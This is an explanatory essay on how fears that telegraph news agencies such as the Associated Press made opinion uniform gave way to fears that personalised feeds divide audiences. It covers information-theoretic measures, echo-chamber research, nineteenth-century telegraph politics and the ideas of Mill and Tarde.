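# From Shared Telegraph News to Personalised Feeds: How the Fear of Uniform Opinion Became a Fear of Divided Opinion

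## What the two fears say and how to measure them

Since the telegraph spread in the mid-nineteenth century, critics of the press have held two opposite fears about how the distribution of news affects public opinion. The older fear is that when a few organisations supply most newspapers, everyone reads the same news, comes under one influence and ends up thinking alike. The newer fear, which grew from the 1990s with cable television and the web, is that people follow such different news that they have too little in common to debate one another.

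The fear of uniform opinion stems partly from news agencies and consolidation. A news agency, or wire service, gathers news once and supplies the same reports to many newspapers or broadcasters; the Associated Press is the best-known American example. Consolidation means that fewer owners come to control news outlets or the services that supply them. *Who Owns the Online Media?* (2026) reports that two news sites with the same owner cover the news more alike than two sites with different owners. The fear of divided opinion has more to do with the personalised feed, a list of items that software chooses and orders for one user, mainly from that user's past behaviour. *Should we worry about filter bubbles?* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues, 2016) points out that before digital media, an outlet generally gave all its users exactly the same content. Subscribers to one newspaper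 therefore had that newspaper in common, while users of one feed may each see different items.

The two fears concern different quantities, so they are not opposite ends of one scale, and evidence against uniformity does not count as evidence of division.

### Three quantities

Within-person diversity is how varied one person's media diet is, and between-person difference is how much people's diets differ from one another. Source concentration is how much of what people see comes from a few original producers, whichever outlet or feed delivers it. People who fear uniform opinion expect high source concentration and little between-person difference, while people who fear divided opinion expect each person's diet to be narrow and different from everyone else's.

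Information theory ties these quantities together in one equation. Let S be the source of an item and U the person who read it. Then

H(S) = H(S|U) + I(S;U)

Here H stands for entropy, a measure of variety in bits. If someone draws one item at random from everything a group of people read, the entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions a good guesser needs to identify its source. It is 2 bits for four equally common sources and 0 for a single source. Uneven shares lower the entropy, so if one of four outlets supplies 70 per cent of the items and the others 10 per cent each, it is about 1.36 bits. The formula is H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), where p(s) is the share of items that come from source s.

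If you learn who read the item before you start guessing, H(S|U) is the average number of questions you still need to ask. It measures within-person diversity, averaged over the group with more weight on heavy readers because they account for more of the items. I(S;U), the mutual information between source and reader, is the average number of questions you save, and it measures between-person difference. It is zero when every reader has the same mix of sources, and it grows as the mixes diverge. Total variety is the sum of within-person diversity and between-person difference. A low total means high source concentration, provided that S is the original producer of an item and not the outlet that delivered it.

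The arithmetic predates its use on news. The economist Henri Theil showed in 1972 that a population's entropy is the sum of a part between groups and an average part within them, which is convenient for measuring segregation (*The Divergence Index*, 2015).

### Four readers and four outlets

Suppose there are four readers and four outlets, and each person reads the same number of items. If everyone reads all four outlets equally, the group's reading contains 2 bits of variety and so does each person's. Knowing the reader's name doesn't help in guessing the source, so 2 = 2 + 0. If each person reads only one outlet, a different one each, the group total is still 2 bits, but the reader's name now identifies the source, so 2 = 0 + 2. If all four read the same single outlet, there is no variety, so 0 = 0 + 0. If two people split their reading equally between outlets A and B, and the other two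 between C and D, the result is 2 = 1 + 1, which is roughly like a country with two partisan presses.

Total variety is 2 bits both when everybody reads everything and when no two people share an outlet, so the total alone cannot distinguish these cases. Within-person diversity is also insufficient alone, because it is zero both when each person has a private newspaper and when the whole town takes the same one. Finding that people have narrow diets therefore does not show that they are drifting apart, since they may all have the same narrow diet. The fear of uniform opinion also combines two claims, that people's diets are identical and that total variety is low. Critics of the news agencies objected to a total near zero, so they would have had little to object to if four people all read all four outlets, even though those people's diets would be identical.

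Suppose now that each of the four outlets has its one loyal reader, and vary only what the outlets print.

| What the four outlets print | Variety counted by outlet (bits) | Variety counted by original source (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own reporting | 2 = 0 + 2 | 2 = 0 + 2 |
| Only the same agency report | 2 = 0 + 2 | 0 = 0 + 0 |
| Half agency copy, half their own reporting | 2 = 0 + 2 | 2 = 1 + 1 |

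Counting by outlet gives the same result in every row, and the readers look as divided as four people can be. Counting by original source gives no variety when all the copy comes from the agency. When half the copy does, the agency is a fifth source that supplies half of all items, and each outlet's own newsroom supplies an eighth. The total variety happens to stay at 2 bits, but the difference between readers halves.

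The supposed shift from a public that was too uniform to one that is too divided needs testing, because people can start to fear division instead of uniformity while the number of original news sources stays small. If a thousand people had separate feeds that all drew on the same few newsrooms, the differences between them would be large when measured by feed and small when measured by source.

Counting by outlet can also hide real differences. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026), a review of methods, describes a study of Swiss news in which a German-speaking Swiss community and a German far-right community both shared articles from the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, though not necessarily the same articles. Any figure for variety therefore depends on whether the researcher counted outlets, articles, topics, political leanings or original producers.

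Shared agency copy makes consolidation harder to study. Two sister papers may carry the same stories because their owner wants it, or because both print what the Associated Press sends to everybody. *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) applies the same equation to outlets instead of readers. Media scholars call variety within each outlet internal pluralism and variety between outlets external pluralism. The paper then splits the overlap between sister outlets into a part that outlets outside the owner's group also share and a part specific to that group. Across 1,364 American news websites, a larger share of Associated Press articles lowered a simple overlap-based score of editorial independence about three times as much as it lowered the corrected score. The simple score therefore counted a good deal of ordinary wire copy as owners' influence.

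Researchers who study recommender systems, the software that ranks items by predicting which ones a user will choose, have drawn similar distinctions. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), a field experiment on the streaming service Spotify, measures the entropy of each listener's podcasts separately from the variation between listeners. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) separately measures the breadth of each user's recommendations, the overlap between users' lists, and how evenly exposure is spread across items.

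Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, do the same with variances instead of entropies. They place every item on a line that represents genre. Between-person difference is the variance of people's average positions on that line, and within-person diversity is the average spread of what each person consumes. Their filter-bubble score divides the first figure by the second. The score can fall because people begin to read more widely or because they all converge on the same popular items. In their computer simulations, recommenders that relied on past consumption lowered the score almost entirely through convergence, while each person's own range barely changed. A lower filter-bubble score can therefore reflect the kind of uniformity that people feared from shared news.

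### Filter bubble, echo chamber and selective exposure

The three terms that dominate the modern debate describe overlapping outcomes with different causes. A filter bubble forms when personalising software narrows what a person sees. An echo chamber is a setting in which people meet mostly views like their own, whether through software, friends or choice. Selective exposure is people's tendency to choose content that agrees with them. Someone who follows only like-minded accounts on a site that lists every post in chronological order is in an echo chamber but not a filter bubble.

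Echo chambers can also form without computers. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues give the example of the "pillars" of Dutch society in the first half of the twentieth century, when Catholics were supposed to read a Catholic newspaper, listen to Catholic radio and join a Catholic sports club, though later historians have doubted that the divisions were so rigid. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues also distinguish self-selected personalisation, in which people choose like-minded sources themselves, from pre-selected personalisation, in which a website or advertiser chooses for them, often without their knowledge. Only pre-selected personalisation can produce a filter bubble.

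Researchers have measured selective exposure the longest. *A critical review of filter bubbles and a comparison with selective exposure* (Dahlgren, 2021) relies on a meta-analysis that found a modest preference for agreeable over challenging information, of 0.36 of a standard deviation overall and 0.46 for politics. Dahlgren also stresses that seeking agreement and avoiding disagreement are separate motives, and that the second is much weaker. People therefore favour information they agree with but still see some that challenges them.

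The literature uses these terms much more loosely than the definitions above. The activist Eli Pariser, who coined "filter bubble" in a 2011 book, described it as "a unique universe of information for each of us", but he applied the phrase to several problems, including the loss of chance discoveries, exposure to one's own opinions and gossip displacing serious news. Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, complains that neither Pariser nor the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised "echo chamber", clearly defined his term, so each research team has had to invent its own definition. Bruns's minimal definitions distinguish an echo chamber, based on whom people connect with, from a filter bubble, based on whom they communicate with, and leave out software. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen reserves "echo chamber" for groups that teach their members to distrust outsiders, so a member could read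 the opposing press every day and still be in one.

Different definitions of the filter bubble lead to different findings. Albert, Leysen and colleagues examined 40 empirical studies in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* and found that researchers looked for the bubble in what the software recommends, what users click or consume, and what users come to prefer. A platform could show a bubble in one of these places and none in the others, so two teams could report opposite results about it without either making an error.

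*A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers 129 studies, of which 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 gave mixed results and 26 gave little or no support. The results correlate closely with method. Studies that map who interacts with whom, usually on one platform and often among people already arguing about vaccines or an election, tend to find echo chambers, while surveys of a person's whole media diet, including television and newspapers, tend not to. Both kinds of study may be right about what they measured. A person whose Facebook contacts all vote the same way may still watch the evening news, so an estimate of within-person diversity from Facebook alone will be too low. The tally of 76 to 26 is poor evidence of how common echo chambers are, because it depends on how many researchers chose each method, and 85 of the 129 studies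 used social media data.

Dahlgren also sees a confusion between a technological claim and a societal one. Recommenders offer users more of what they have already clicked, which is easy to show and rather trivial. The interesting claim is that this drives whole societies apart, which he considers weakly supported.

### What people are shown, what they read and what they believe

Each quantity in the equation depends on whether S describes the items that reach a person or the items that the person reads. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, measured both on one mobile news app over the first half of 2026, using 1,583 user profiles, about 95,000 logged recommendations and 17,512 clicks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the entropy of news categories was 0.84 in the recommendations and 0.54 in the clicks. The largest category made up 37 per cent of recommendations and 69 per cent of clicks.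 An auditor would therefore have called the app diverse from the recommendation logs alone, or its users narrow from the clicks alone.

Part of that gap is an artefact, because people click on far fewer items than they are offered and small samples look less varied than large ones. A reader with a single recorded click always has an entropy of zero. When Park randomly reduced each user's recommendations to match their number of clicks, the average gap shrank to 0.03 among people with at least five clicks and nearly vanished among those with ten or more. Other measures of concentration still showed that clicks were somewhat narrower. The same problem affects the equation for total variety. With one recorded item per reader, H(S|U) is zero by construction and all the variety appears as difference between people, so sparse data will always seem to confirm the fear of divided opinion.

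The logs also have limits as a record of either layer. Most of the clicks in Park's data came through headline modules, category tabs and other parts of the app. Of the clicks he could compare with a same-day recommendation list, only 11 per cent were on articles in that list. A logged recommendation may never have appeared on the screen, and a click shows that someone opened an article but not whether they read it. Sharing a post is weaker evidence still, since people share articles they have not read or do not endorse.

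Both fears also depend on a further step, from what people read to what they believe. Critics of the news agencies objected to identical paragraphs because they expected them to produce identical opinions, and critics of personalised feeds expect separate news diets to produce hostile camps. However, people's news diets can change without a measurable change in their opinions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a randomised experiment on Facebook during the 2020 American presidential election, in which researchers reduced how much users saw from like-minded sources and found no measurable effect on polarisation in their beliefs or attitudes. The experiment covered one platform and one campaign, so it does not rule out slower effects over years, but it does show that a change in what people see cannot be used as a measure of change in what they think.

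## One telegraph service for most newspapers, 1846–1900

American newspapers began sharing news in the 1840s because telegraph time was scarce and expensive. An early line carried only one message at a time, so a reporter with a long dispatch kept every other paper waiting. Editors saved time and money by splitting the cost of a single dispatch. The Associated Press grew out of that arrangement, and by the late 1860s almost every American newspaper reader saw its reports daily.

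### The saving from one common report

Line time was still scarce a generation later. In December 1873, William Orton, president of the Western Union Telegraph Company, described in *A Letter to the Postmaster-General* how the company had sent the President's annual message and two other documents, 11,640 words in all, from Washington to New York. Eight wires, with an operator at each end, carried the text in about an hour, at about 24 words a minute per wire, and the operators made six copies. Six newspapers that each sent the documents separately would have used 48 hours of wire time instead of eight.

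The saving in money was larger. Western Union's 1869 pamphlet *The proposed union of the telegraph and postal systems* gives 57 cents as the average price of a telegram, or 5.7 cents a word if a typical telegram had ten paid words. A newspaper that ordered its own long report got discounts, which rose to two-thirds on words after the first thousand, so 2,000 words would have cost it about $54. Newspapers that took the common report paid on average less than a fifth of a cent a word, or about $3.50 for the same length. The comparison is rough, because rates varied with distance and many telegrams had more than ten words, but even a large error would leave the common report far cheaper.

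The pamphlet also explains how one report reached many towns. An agent of the newspapers' association in New York compiled the report for the upstate papers and gave it to a telegraph operator, who sent it once. Devices called repeaters passed the signal on to connecting lines, so operators in seventeen towns, from Poughkeepsie and Buffalo to Burlington in Vermont and Scranton in Pennsylvania, heard the clicks at the same time. Each operator wrote out the report on layers of copying paper, with one sheet for each local newspaper. Adding another town would have required little more than one more operator.

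In *Trading Facts*, an economic history of the news agencies, Bakker (2007) uses their cost structure to explain why so few survived. An agency had to pay for its correspondents, offices and leased lines however many customers it had, but serving one more customer cost it hardly anything, so its average cost fell as it grew. A newcomer had to spend as much on gathering news but had fewer subscribers to cover the cost.

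News is also hard to sell. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they know it, and then they have no need to pay for it. Agencies avoided this problem by selling subscriptions to everything they gathered. A subscribing editor could then print another agency item at no extra cost, while an item from the paper's own reporter cost wages. Subscriptions therefore encouraged newspapers to print the same copy, even when their editors had no wish to match other papers.

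Readers in different towns also began to get the same news at nearly the same time. Bakker divides the United States of 1830 into twelve zones by how long news took to arrive from New York, from one day in the nearest to six weeks in the farthest, with an average of 14 days. Better transport had cut the average to 3.5 days by 1857. Bakker assumes that news sent by telegraph took a quarter of a day to reach every zone, which he considers a generous allowance. These figures are averages over zones, not readers, and are based on travel times rather than records of when people saw the news. Still, they show why merchants could now assume that their competitors had the same news.

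### The Associated Press and Western Union

Blondheim (2004), in *Rehearsal for Media Regulation*, dates the New York Associated Press to 1846, while Bakker dates it to 1857, when two older news associations merged. Its members had the advantage of a port where European news came ashore. Blondheim (1994), in *News Over the Wires*, argues that the telegraph strengthened this advantage, even though it could carry news to every town at once, because a line took one message at a time and whoever controlled the line decided which news travelled on it. By 1867 the Associated Press was a coalition of regional press associations that the New York papers dominated. The regional associations sent in news from their own areas and received the news they needed from elsewhere.

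Western Union grew in the same years by buying up smaller telegraph companies. In 1866 it absorbed its last large rival and held more than 90 per cent of the American telegraph business. Contemporaries called Western Union and the Associated Press "a double-headed monopoly". Kovarik (2023) describes in *Three monopolies that built the telegraph* how Western Union carried Associated Press reports at rates that no competing agency could get, and the Associated Press in return protected Western Union from criticism in the newspapers.

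Blondheim observes that Western Union was a household name even though only a small minority of Americans sent telegrams, while few people had heard of its partner, the Associated Press, even though practically everyone who could read saw its news each day. Readers could hardly object to their paper and the next town's paper sharing a news supplier if they did not know about it.

Members of the association paid for exclusivity as well as news. In the contract behind the Illinois Supreme Court's *Inter-Ocean Publishing Co. v. Associated Press* (1900), the agency promised not to supply any additional newspaper in the member's territory without that member's written consent. *The Associated Press Antitrust Suit* (Blanchard, 1987) reports that 278 of the 603 members held such "protest rights" in 1900. In more than a hundred cases the right covered a radius of 60 miles around the member's city.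 Between 1900 and 1928, a hundred newspapers applied for membership against an existing protest right, and six won the necessary four-fifths vote. The United States Supreme Court did not end the practice until 1945.

A separate rule forbade members to buy news from any agency that the directors had declared "antagonistic". Protest rights limited how many newspapers in a city could offer national news, while the ban limited how many original sources each newspaper could draw on. In the terms of the previous section, only the ban raised source concentration within the papers people already read.

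### The European cartel and the ready-printed page

Three European agencies, each named after its founder, dominated the international trade in news: Havas in Paris, Wolff in Berlin and Reuters in London. Havas and Reuter agreed in 1856 to exchange stock-market and other business data. Bakker dates the full cartel from about 1859 to the 1930s and considers it firmest between about 1870 and the First World War. Each agency had an exclusive right to gather news in its own part of the world, divided mostly along colonial and cultural lines, and supplied the others with what it found. The Associated Press took part for the United States. Like the New York editors, the agencies saved money by not gathering the same news twice.

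The arrangement spread common copy much farther than the American one did. According to Nalbach's *The Grand Telegraphic Alliance*, the agencies had a near-monopoly on telegraphic dispatches in nearly all newspapers at home, in the overseas empires, in South America, and even in Russia and Japan. Australian papers went further and formed a single cooperative that bought foreign news only from Reuters. Reuters in turn took Australian news only from the cooperative, so a Sydney editor who disliked a Reuters telegram had no alternative.

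Small American weeklies that could not afford telegraph news shared cheaper ready-made material. In 1861 Ansel Nash Kellogg, who edited a weekly in Baraboo, Wisconsin, lost his printer to the Civil War. He began buying sheets that a Madison daily had printed on one side, and he printed his own news on the other. In 1865 he set up a business in Chicago to sell such sheets to other country papers. Each sheet came with two finished pages of general news, fiction and advertisements, and it cost little more than blank paper because advertisers paid for much of it. From the 1880s suppliers also sold stereotype plates, metal casts of ready-set columns that an editor could cut up and arrange. By the end of the century several thousand weeklies used the sheets or the plates.

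A four-page weekly of this kind is like the outlets in the earlier example, which fill half their space with common copy. Subscribers in two towns read the same serial story but different local news of fairs, elections and funerals. Without the common copy, many of these editors would probably have published a thinner paper or none, rather than a more original one.

### What the critics objected to

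The best-known American opponents of the two companies complained mostly about who ran the service, what it cost and who could buy it. They seldom argued that a shared report would make people think alike. Social theorists such as John Stuart Mill and Gabriel Tarde were more likely to expect that.

Joseph Medill of the *Chicago Tribune* sounded like the harshest critic. Blanchard records that he called the New York Associated Press "a monopoly in the worst sense of the word". But he was a customer who wanted better terms. He worked to form the Western Associated Press and to win it more representation in the national organisation, which was in open conflict in 1866 and 1867. A larger say for Chicago would have changed who compiled the news report, but subscribers to the *Tribune* and its counterparts would still have read the same report.

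The campaigners for a postal telegraph, a service run by or with the Post Office, complained mainly about price. In 1868 Representative Elihu Washburne of Illinois proposed that the government build its own line between Washington and New York, because he thought American telegraph service was expensive, uncertain and confined to the larger towns. Gardiner Hubbard, a Boston lawyer who later became the first president of the Bell Telephone Company, published a letter to the Postmaster-General whose title promised a remedy for "the present High Rates". He wanted Congress to charter a private company that would work with the Post Office and run lines to every place with at least 5,000 inhabitants. John Creswell, the Postmaster-General, wrote in 1873 that arbitrary and unnecessarily high charges almost prohibited ordinary people from using the telegraph, and he recommended that the government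 build its own lines. Cheaper telegrams might have made the news more varied, since editors could have afforded more dispatches from their own reporters, but that would have been a side effect of these plans.

*Anti-Monopoly in the Media Industries* (Lebovic, 2023) recounts that Henry George, the economist who later proposed a single tax on land, became interested in monopoly after he failed to buy a wire subscription for his San Francisco newspaper. He complained that he could not get the shared news report, not that too many newspapers carried it.

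Kovarik counts 96 bills and resolutions and 48 committee reports on the two monopolies between 1870 and 1910, but he gives no source for the figures. Orton's letter of 1873 allows a partial check, because it goes through the eight measures before Congress from 1866 to 1873. Three of them were Hubbard's plan, introduced again in a later session or in the other chamber. If later Congresses behaved similarly, the 96 bills and resolutions contained far fewer than 96 separate proposals. All eight measures dealt with the building, ownership or pricing of telegraph lines, and none, as Orton described them, regulated a news agency. Kovarik's total strongly suggests that Congress kept returning to the telegraph question for decades, but it does little to show that Congress feared uniform opinion.

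### The reply about cheap news

Western Union replied to Washburne that its arrangement with the newspapers put the world's news within reach of the poorest citizen, and that his bill would cost the press an extra million dollars a year. Washburne proposed a rate of a cent a word, with a discount of up to half for newspapers. At half a cent, the 294.5 million words that newspapers received each year would have cost nearly $1.5 million, compared with the $521,509 they were paying. This calculation favoured the company because it assumed a charge for every copy delivered, not for every transmission. A government line that charged once for a report to seventeen towns might have been no more expensive.

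The evidence is stronger for the broader claim that sharing brought distant news to papers that could not otherwise have had it. *The Times* of London was one of very few newspapers with its own network of foreign correspondents. Its competitors, which had multiplied quickly after Britain abolished the newspaper duty in the 1850s, could not afford one and bought their foreign news from Reuter, according to Bakker. Even the Illinois judges who ruled against the Associated Press accepted that almost no newspaper could pay for such an organisation alone.

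Both the critics and the defenders could therefore be right about the same newspaper. A reader in Elmira who had once read mainly local items could now follow Washington, Chicago and London every morning, which made that person's reading more varied. But it also became more like the reading of someone in Utica, who got the same dispatches. The size of this second effect depends on how many columns the agency filled. Western Union's totals show that a great deal of common copy circulated, but not what share of the average page it took up.

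### Why Congress did not act

Congress passed one law, the Telegraph Act of 1866, and it made later action harder. Western Union's mergers that year gave it an almost complete monopoly, and Congress discussed whether to encourage competitors, control rates or buy the lines. The Act was milder than these options and let any telegraph company build along military and post roads. In return, companies that accepted the Act agreed that the Postmaster-General would set the price of government messages, and that after five years the United States could buy their property at a value set by five appraisers.

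Orton read the Act as a contract that bound both sides, under which the government could buy Western Union at a fair price but could not compete with it. In the session of 1868–69, a House committee took the same view and reported unanimously against Washburne's bill, Hubbard's bill and a third proposal. That left purchase, but the parties were far apart on price. Creswell estimated that the country's whole telegraph system could be rebuilt for $11.88 million. The only witness whose estimate he attached to his report put the cost at about $18.25 million before import duties. Orton said the companies' property had a market value of at least $50 million.

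The reformers also disagreed with one another. In 1870 a House select committee considered both Hubbard's plan and a bill for the government to buy all the lines. It let its members print a report in favour of each, and the House sent both back. A Senate committee recommended Hubbard's plan, but the Senate postponed it indefinitely. Creswell would not support Hubbard's plan either, because he thought the government should run the service itself or stay out, and should not favour one private company over another.

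Many opponents did not trust the government to run the telegraph. The Post Office was already losing about $6 million a year, and the country was still paying for the Civil War. Newspaper editorials that Western Union reprinted in its pamphlet warned of abuse during elections. The *Cincinnati Gazette* asked its readers to imagine a presidential campaign in which one party controlled the telegraph and read every private message. The *New York Tribune* recalled that under Andrew Jackson the Postmaster-General had tacitly approved the rifling of the mails for abolitionist documents, and it wanted neither its opponents nor its friends to run the telegraph during an election.

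Orton said that the press almost unanimously opposed a postal telegraph. That may have been true, but newspapers in the Associated Press had a financial reason to oppose it, because Western Union carried their reports at a price that, by its own account, barely covered the cost. Orton also had an interest in the matter, since the bills threatened his company. Readers can check his list of what each committee did against the printed reports of Congress, but his claim that few citizens wanted a postal telegraph deserves less trust.

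In *The Telegraph Act of 1866*, Joshua Wolff thinks that historians dismiss the Act too readily. By accepting its terms, Western Union acknowledged that the government had a legitimate interest in how it ran the telegraph, and a government purchase remained possible. But later attempts, including one by Postmaster-General John Wanamaker around 1890, met similar resistance, and the government never bought the lines.

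A successful bill might have made telegrams cheaper without giving readers more sources of news. Governments owned the telegraph in most of continental Europe, and Britain bought out its private companies in 1870, but Havas, Wolff and Reuters still dominated their home markets. A large agency's cost advantage came mostly from gathering the news once for many customers, regardless of who owned the wires.

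### The election of 1876 and the claim to report only facts

Critics had a stronger case that the news was being manipulated after the presidential election of 1876, in which the Republican Rutherford B. Hayes narrowly defeated the Democrat Samuel Tilden after a long dispute over the count. Blondheim finds that the Associated Press's coverage heavily favoured Hayes even as the agency cultivated a reputation for neutrality. William Henry Smith, the general agent of the Western Associated Press, was a close friend of Hayes, and Democrats began calling the service the "Hayesociated Press". The *Gazette* and the *Tribune* had expected a government telegraph to give one party control of the news during an election, and the same danger had now appeared under a private one.

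The complaint was about bias, but shared news made the bias matter more. A partisan newspaper mostly reached readers who had chosen it for its politics, while a slanted agency report also reached readers of the other side's newspapers, who did not know where it came from. Blondheim judges the coverage, not its effect on voters, so the episode shows that one organisation was in a position to influence opinion across the country, but not whether it succeeded.

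The agencies' usual defence was that they supplied facts and left opinions to the newspapers. Lawrence Gobright, the Associated Press's agent in Washington, told a House committee in 1862 that his instructions allowed him to send facts but not to comment on them, because his dispatches went to papers of all political views. In 1871 the board of Reuters worried about "our character for impartiality on which we mainly depend for success". The defence makes some commercial sense, since an agency that sells to both Republican and Democratic papers loses customers if either side finds its reports unusable. Papers could still write whatever editorials they liked about the same dispatch. By this argument, readers would share the same facts and go on disagreeing about them.

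Nalbach adds that the agencies relied on state telegraph offices, part-time local informants and one another's reports, and that with so many people involved it was difficult to push any single agenda through the whole network. But the same reliance opened the news to pressure from governments and banks. *“Poisoned at the Source”?* (2003), a later article by Nalbach, uses company and government records to argue that funders and official sources filtered world news, even if they did not poison it. In 1865, for example, bankers including Gerson Bleichröder, Bismarck's banker, put new capital into Wolff's agency.

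Letters from 1905 show how a news agency could serve a paymaster by sending facts without comment. Russia, at war and in revolution, needed French lenders, and its finance ministry was paying Havas 5,000 francs a month that summer. In December Havas complained to its correspondent in St Petersburg that his telegrams were too gloomy and were causing the agency serious difficulties, and told him to send "Facts, without commentary, if you please." The instruction resembles Gobright's, but its purpose was to make the news from Russia less alarming. An agency that never printed an opinion still chose which facts to send, and editors far from the event had little to compare them with.

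### The Inter-Ocean case

An Illinois court took up that lack of comparison in 1900. The *Inter-Ocean*, a Chicago newspaper, had a contract to receive the Associated Press's night report for ninety-two years from 1893. It also bought news from the *New York Sun*'s agency, which covered some important stories that the Associated Press missed. The Associated Press had declared the *Sun*'s agency antagonistic, and a member that bought from it risked suspension or a fine of up to $1,000. Two other Chicago papers complained, but before the Associated Press's directors could hear the complaint, the *Inter-Ocean* asked a court to stop them from cutting off its news.

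Two lower courts refused, but the Illinois Supreme Court reversed them in February 1900. It held that the Associated Press, though a private corporation, had put its business to a public use, much like the grain warehouse owners in an earlier federal case. Newspapers had come to depend so completely on its reports that a paper without them would soon be practically worthless. The agency's charter also allowed it to build telegraph lines, a public business, although it had never done so. The agency therefore had to sell its news, without discrimination, to any publisher who wanted to print it.

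The court then struck down the ban on rival agencies because it tended to create a monopoly. If the Associated Press could enforce the ban, it could decide what kind of news the papers published, and "whether true or false, there could be no check on it" from other sources. Of all the American objections in these years, this comes closest to the fear of uniform news, since the judges saw a danger in many newspapers having one source. But they worried about errors that nobody could catch and about a corporation abusing its power, and did not suggest that readers of the same reports would come to hold the same opinions.

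The two parts of the ruling would also have affected readers differently. A right to buy the report would have helped papers like Henry George's, and it would have put the same Associated Press copy into more newspapers. A city could have gained several new dailies this way and still had only one account of events in Washington. The freedom to buy from a second agency would have given existing papers more sources.

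Neither change lasted. In January 1901 the Missouri Supreme Court's *The State ex rel. Star Publishing Company v. The Associated Press* (1901) reached the opposite conclusion and declined to make the agency supply a St. Louis newspaper. By then the Associated Press's members had closed the Illinois corporation, in 1900, and organised a new one in New York as a membership association, in which they could again vote on whether to admit a competitor.

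## Writers who expected everyone to think alike, 1859–1909

The judges in the *Inter-Ocean* case feared that if one agency supplied the news, nobody could catch its errors. Philosophers and sociologists, by contrast, expected people who read the same things to end up thinking alike, and they wrote more about newspapers, schools and railways than about news agencies.

### Mill's five causes of sameness

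John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), recalled that different ranks, trades and neighbourhoods had once lived in what might be called different worlds. Comparatively speaking, he wrote, "they now read the same things, listen to the same things", go to the same places and have the same hopes and fears.

Mill named five causes of this growing uniformity. Political change was narrowing the gap between high and low ranks. Education brought people under the same influences and gave them a common stock of facts and sentiments. Better means of communication put people from distant places in personal contact and kept them moving from one town to another. Commerce and manufacturing spread moderate comfort and opened even the highest positions to general competition. He thought the most powerful cause was the rule of public opinion over the state. Once politicians no longer thought of resisting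 the public's will, nobody powerful had a reason to protect unpopular views.

Mill's chapter never mentions the telegraph. His list includes "improvement in the means of communication", but he explains this in terms of travel and migration. The omission is not surprising, since the London papers had only begun buying Reuter's telegrams the year before. Mill was therefore not a critic of wire news, although his sentence about reading the same things describes its effect rather well.

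Mill does discuss newspapers earlier in the chapter. He says the mass of people no longer take their opinions from dignitaries in Church or State, or from books. Men much like themselves do their thinking for them, on the spur of the moment, through the newspapers. Mill is describing the influence of equals on one another, whereas opponents of Western Union and the Associated Press objected to a few companies controlling what everyone else received. Hundreds of independent newspapers, each written by ordinary men for ordinary men, would fit his description. The uniformity he feared did not require a small number of sources, so breaking up a news monopoly would not have cured it.

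Mill's evidence that people were becoming more alike is thin, and he gives no figures. He cites the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville, who had remarked that Frenchmen resembled one another more than those of the previous generation had, and adds that this was far more true of the English. His warning example is a Victorian caricature of China as a country that had been stationary for thousands of years because its people had all learned the same maxims. The chapter is stronger on why sameness would matter. If most opinions are half-truths, people need to meet others who hold the missing half.

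Mill expected opinion to change. He wrote that the despotism of custom in Europe "does not preclude change, provided all change together". For example, everyone had to dress like other people, but the fashion could change once or twice a year.

The book also contains something close to the modern fear of divided audiences. In the chapter on free discussion, Mill concedes that open debate often makes partisans more sectarian, because they reject a truth more violently when their opponents state it. Calmer bystanders who hear both sides do benefit, but when people attend to only one side, he says, errors harden into prejudices. Because Mill feared both uniformity and one-sided reading in 1859, the later change of mood is harder to describe as a simple reversal.

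### Tarde's public of people who never meet

In his essay collection *L'opinion et la foule* (1901), the French sociologist Gabriel Tarde explained how a newspaper might produce agreement among strangers. He distinguished a crowd from a public. People in a crowd stand close enough to see and hear one another, so a crowd cannot grow beyond the reach of a voice. The members of a public sit at home, scattered over a large territory, reading the same newspaper. Gustave Le Bon had called the age the era of crowds, and Tarde replied that it was the era of the public, or of publics.

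In his account, these readers form a group because each knows that many other people hold the same idea at the same moment. Apart from anything the journalist writes, that knowledge makes them more curious and pulls their judgement towards that of the majority or, in some cases, of an elite. Readers generally notice neither influence.

Tarde supports this with an observation. A man avidly reads a newspaper that he takes for today's, then sees that it is a month old, or even yesterday's, and at once loses interest. The events are as interesting as before, so Tarde concludes that the pleasure came from an unconscious sense of reading along with many others.

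Old news may instead interest readers less because it is less useful and they have probably heard it. Tarde partly answers this by distinguishing the topical from the recent. Everything about Napoleon had been topical in France in the 1890s, decades after his death. Meanwhile, during the Dreyfus affair, the long dispute over a Jewish officer whom a French military court had wrongly convicted of treason, important events in Africa and Asia seemed to have nothing topical about them. These examples show that interest does not depend only on how recent an event is. They do not show that readers were interested *because* others were, since newspapers also gave Dreyfus far more space and the story was gripping in itself. Separating these causes would require giving readers the same article and telling them different things about how many people were reading it.

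Tarde's theory depends on speed. During the French Revolution, Paris newspapers reached the south two or three times a week, eight days after publication. Tarde thought that reading them was then hardly different from reading a book, because readers could not feel that others were reading the same news at the same time. Printing, the railway and the telegraph together changed this. Unlike Mill, he gives the telegraph a role, but chiefly in letting people read the news at the same time. He says much less about how it led rival newspapers to print the same copy.

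*Arythmie et médias* (Michon, 2010) quotes another passage in which Tarde makes a bolder claim. Where the levelling of social conditions had not yet begun, he wrote, building railways and putting up telegraph poles was enough to start it. He argued that North America had become democratic early because nowhere else did people travel so fast or exchange so many letters and telegrams. The dates do not support this, since Tocqueville made his American journey in 1831 and 1832, when the country had hardly any railways and its first telegraph line was more than a decade away. Steamboats and the post may have helped, but the telegraph cannot have caused the democracy he saw.

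### How newspapers supply conversation

Tarde thought conversation persuaded people as well as print did. He argued that talk in salons and cafés created the reading public before the Revolution, and that from the Revolution on, clubs and café meetings grew out of newspaper readership. In the passages Michon collects, Tarde defined conversation as talk with no immediate practical use. He thought people paid each other the most spontaneous attention during conversation, and influenced one another through voice, expression and gesture as well as words. He even credited it with making people's judgements of the usefulness of goods uniform, and so with creating economic value. A newspaper that chose the day's subject of conversation could therefore have a large effect on opinion even if its own arguments were weak.

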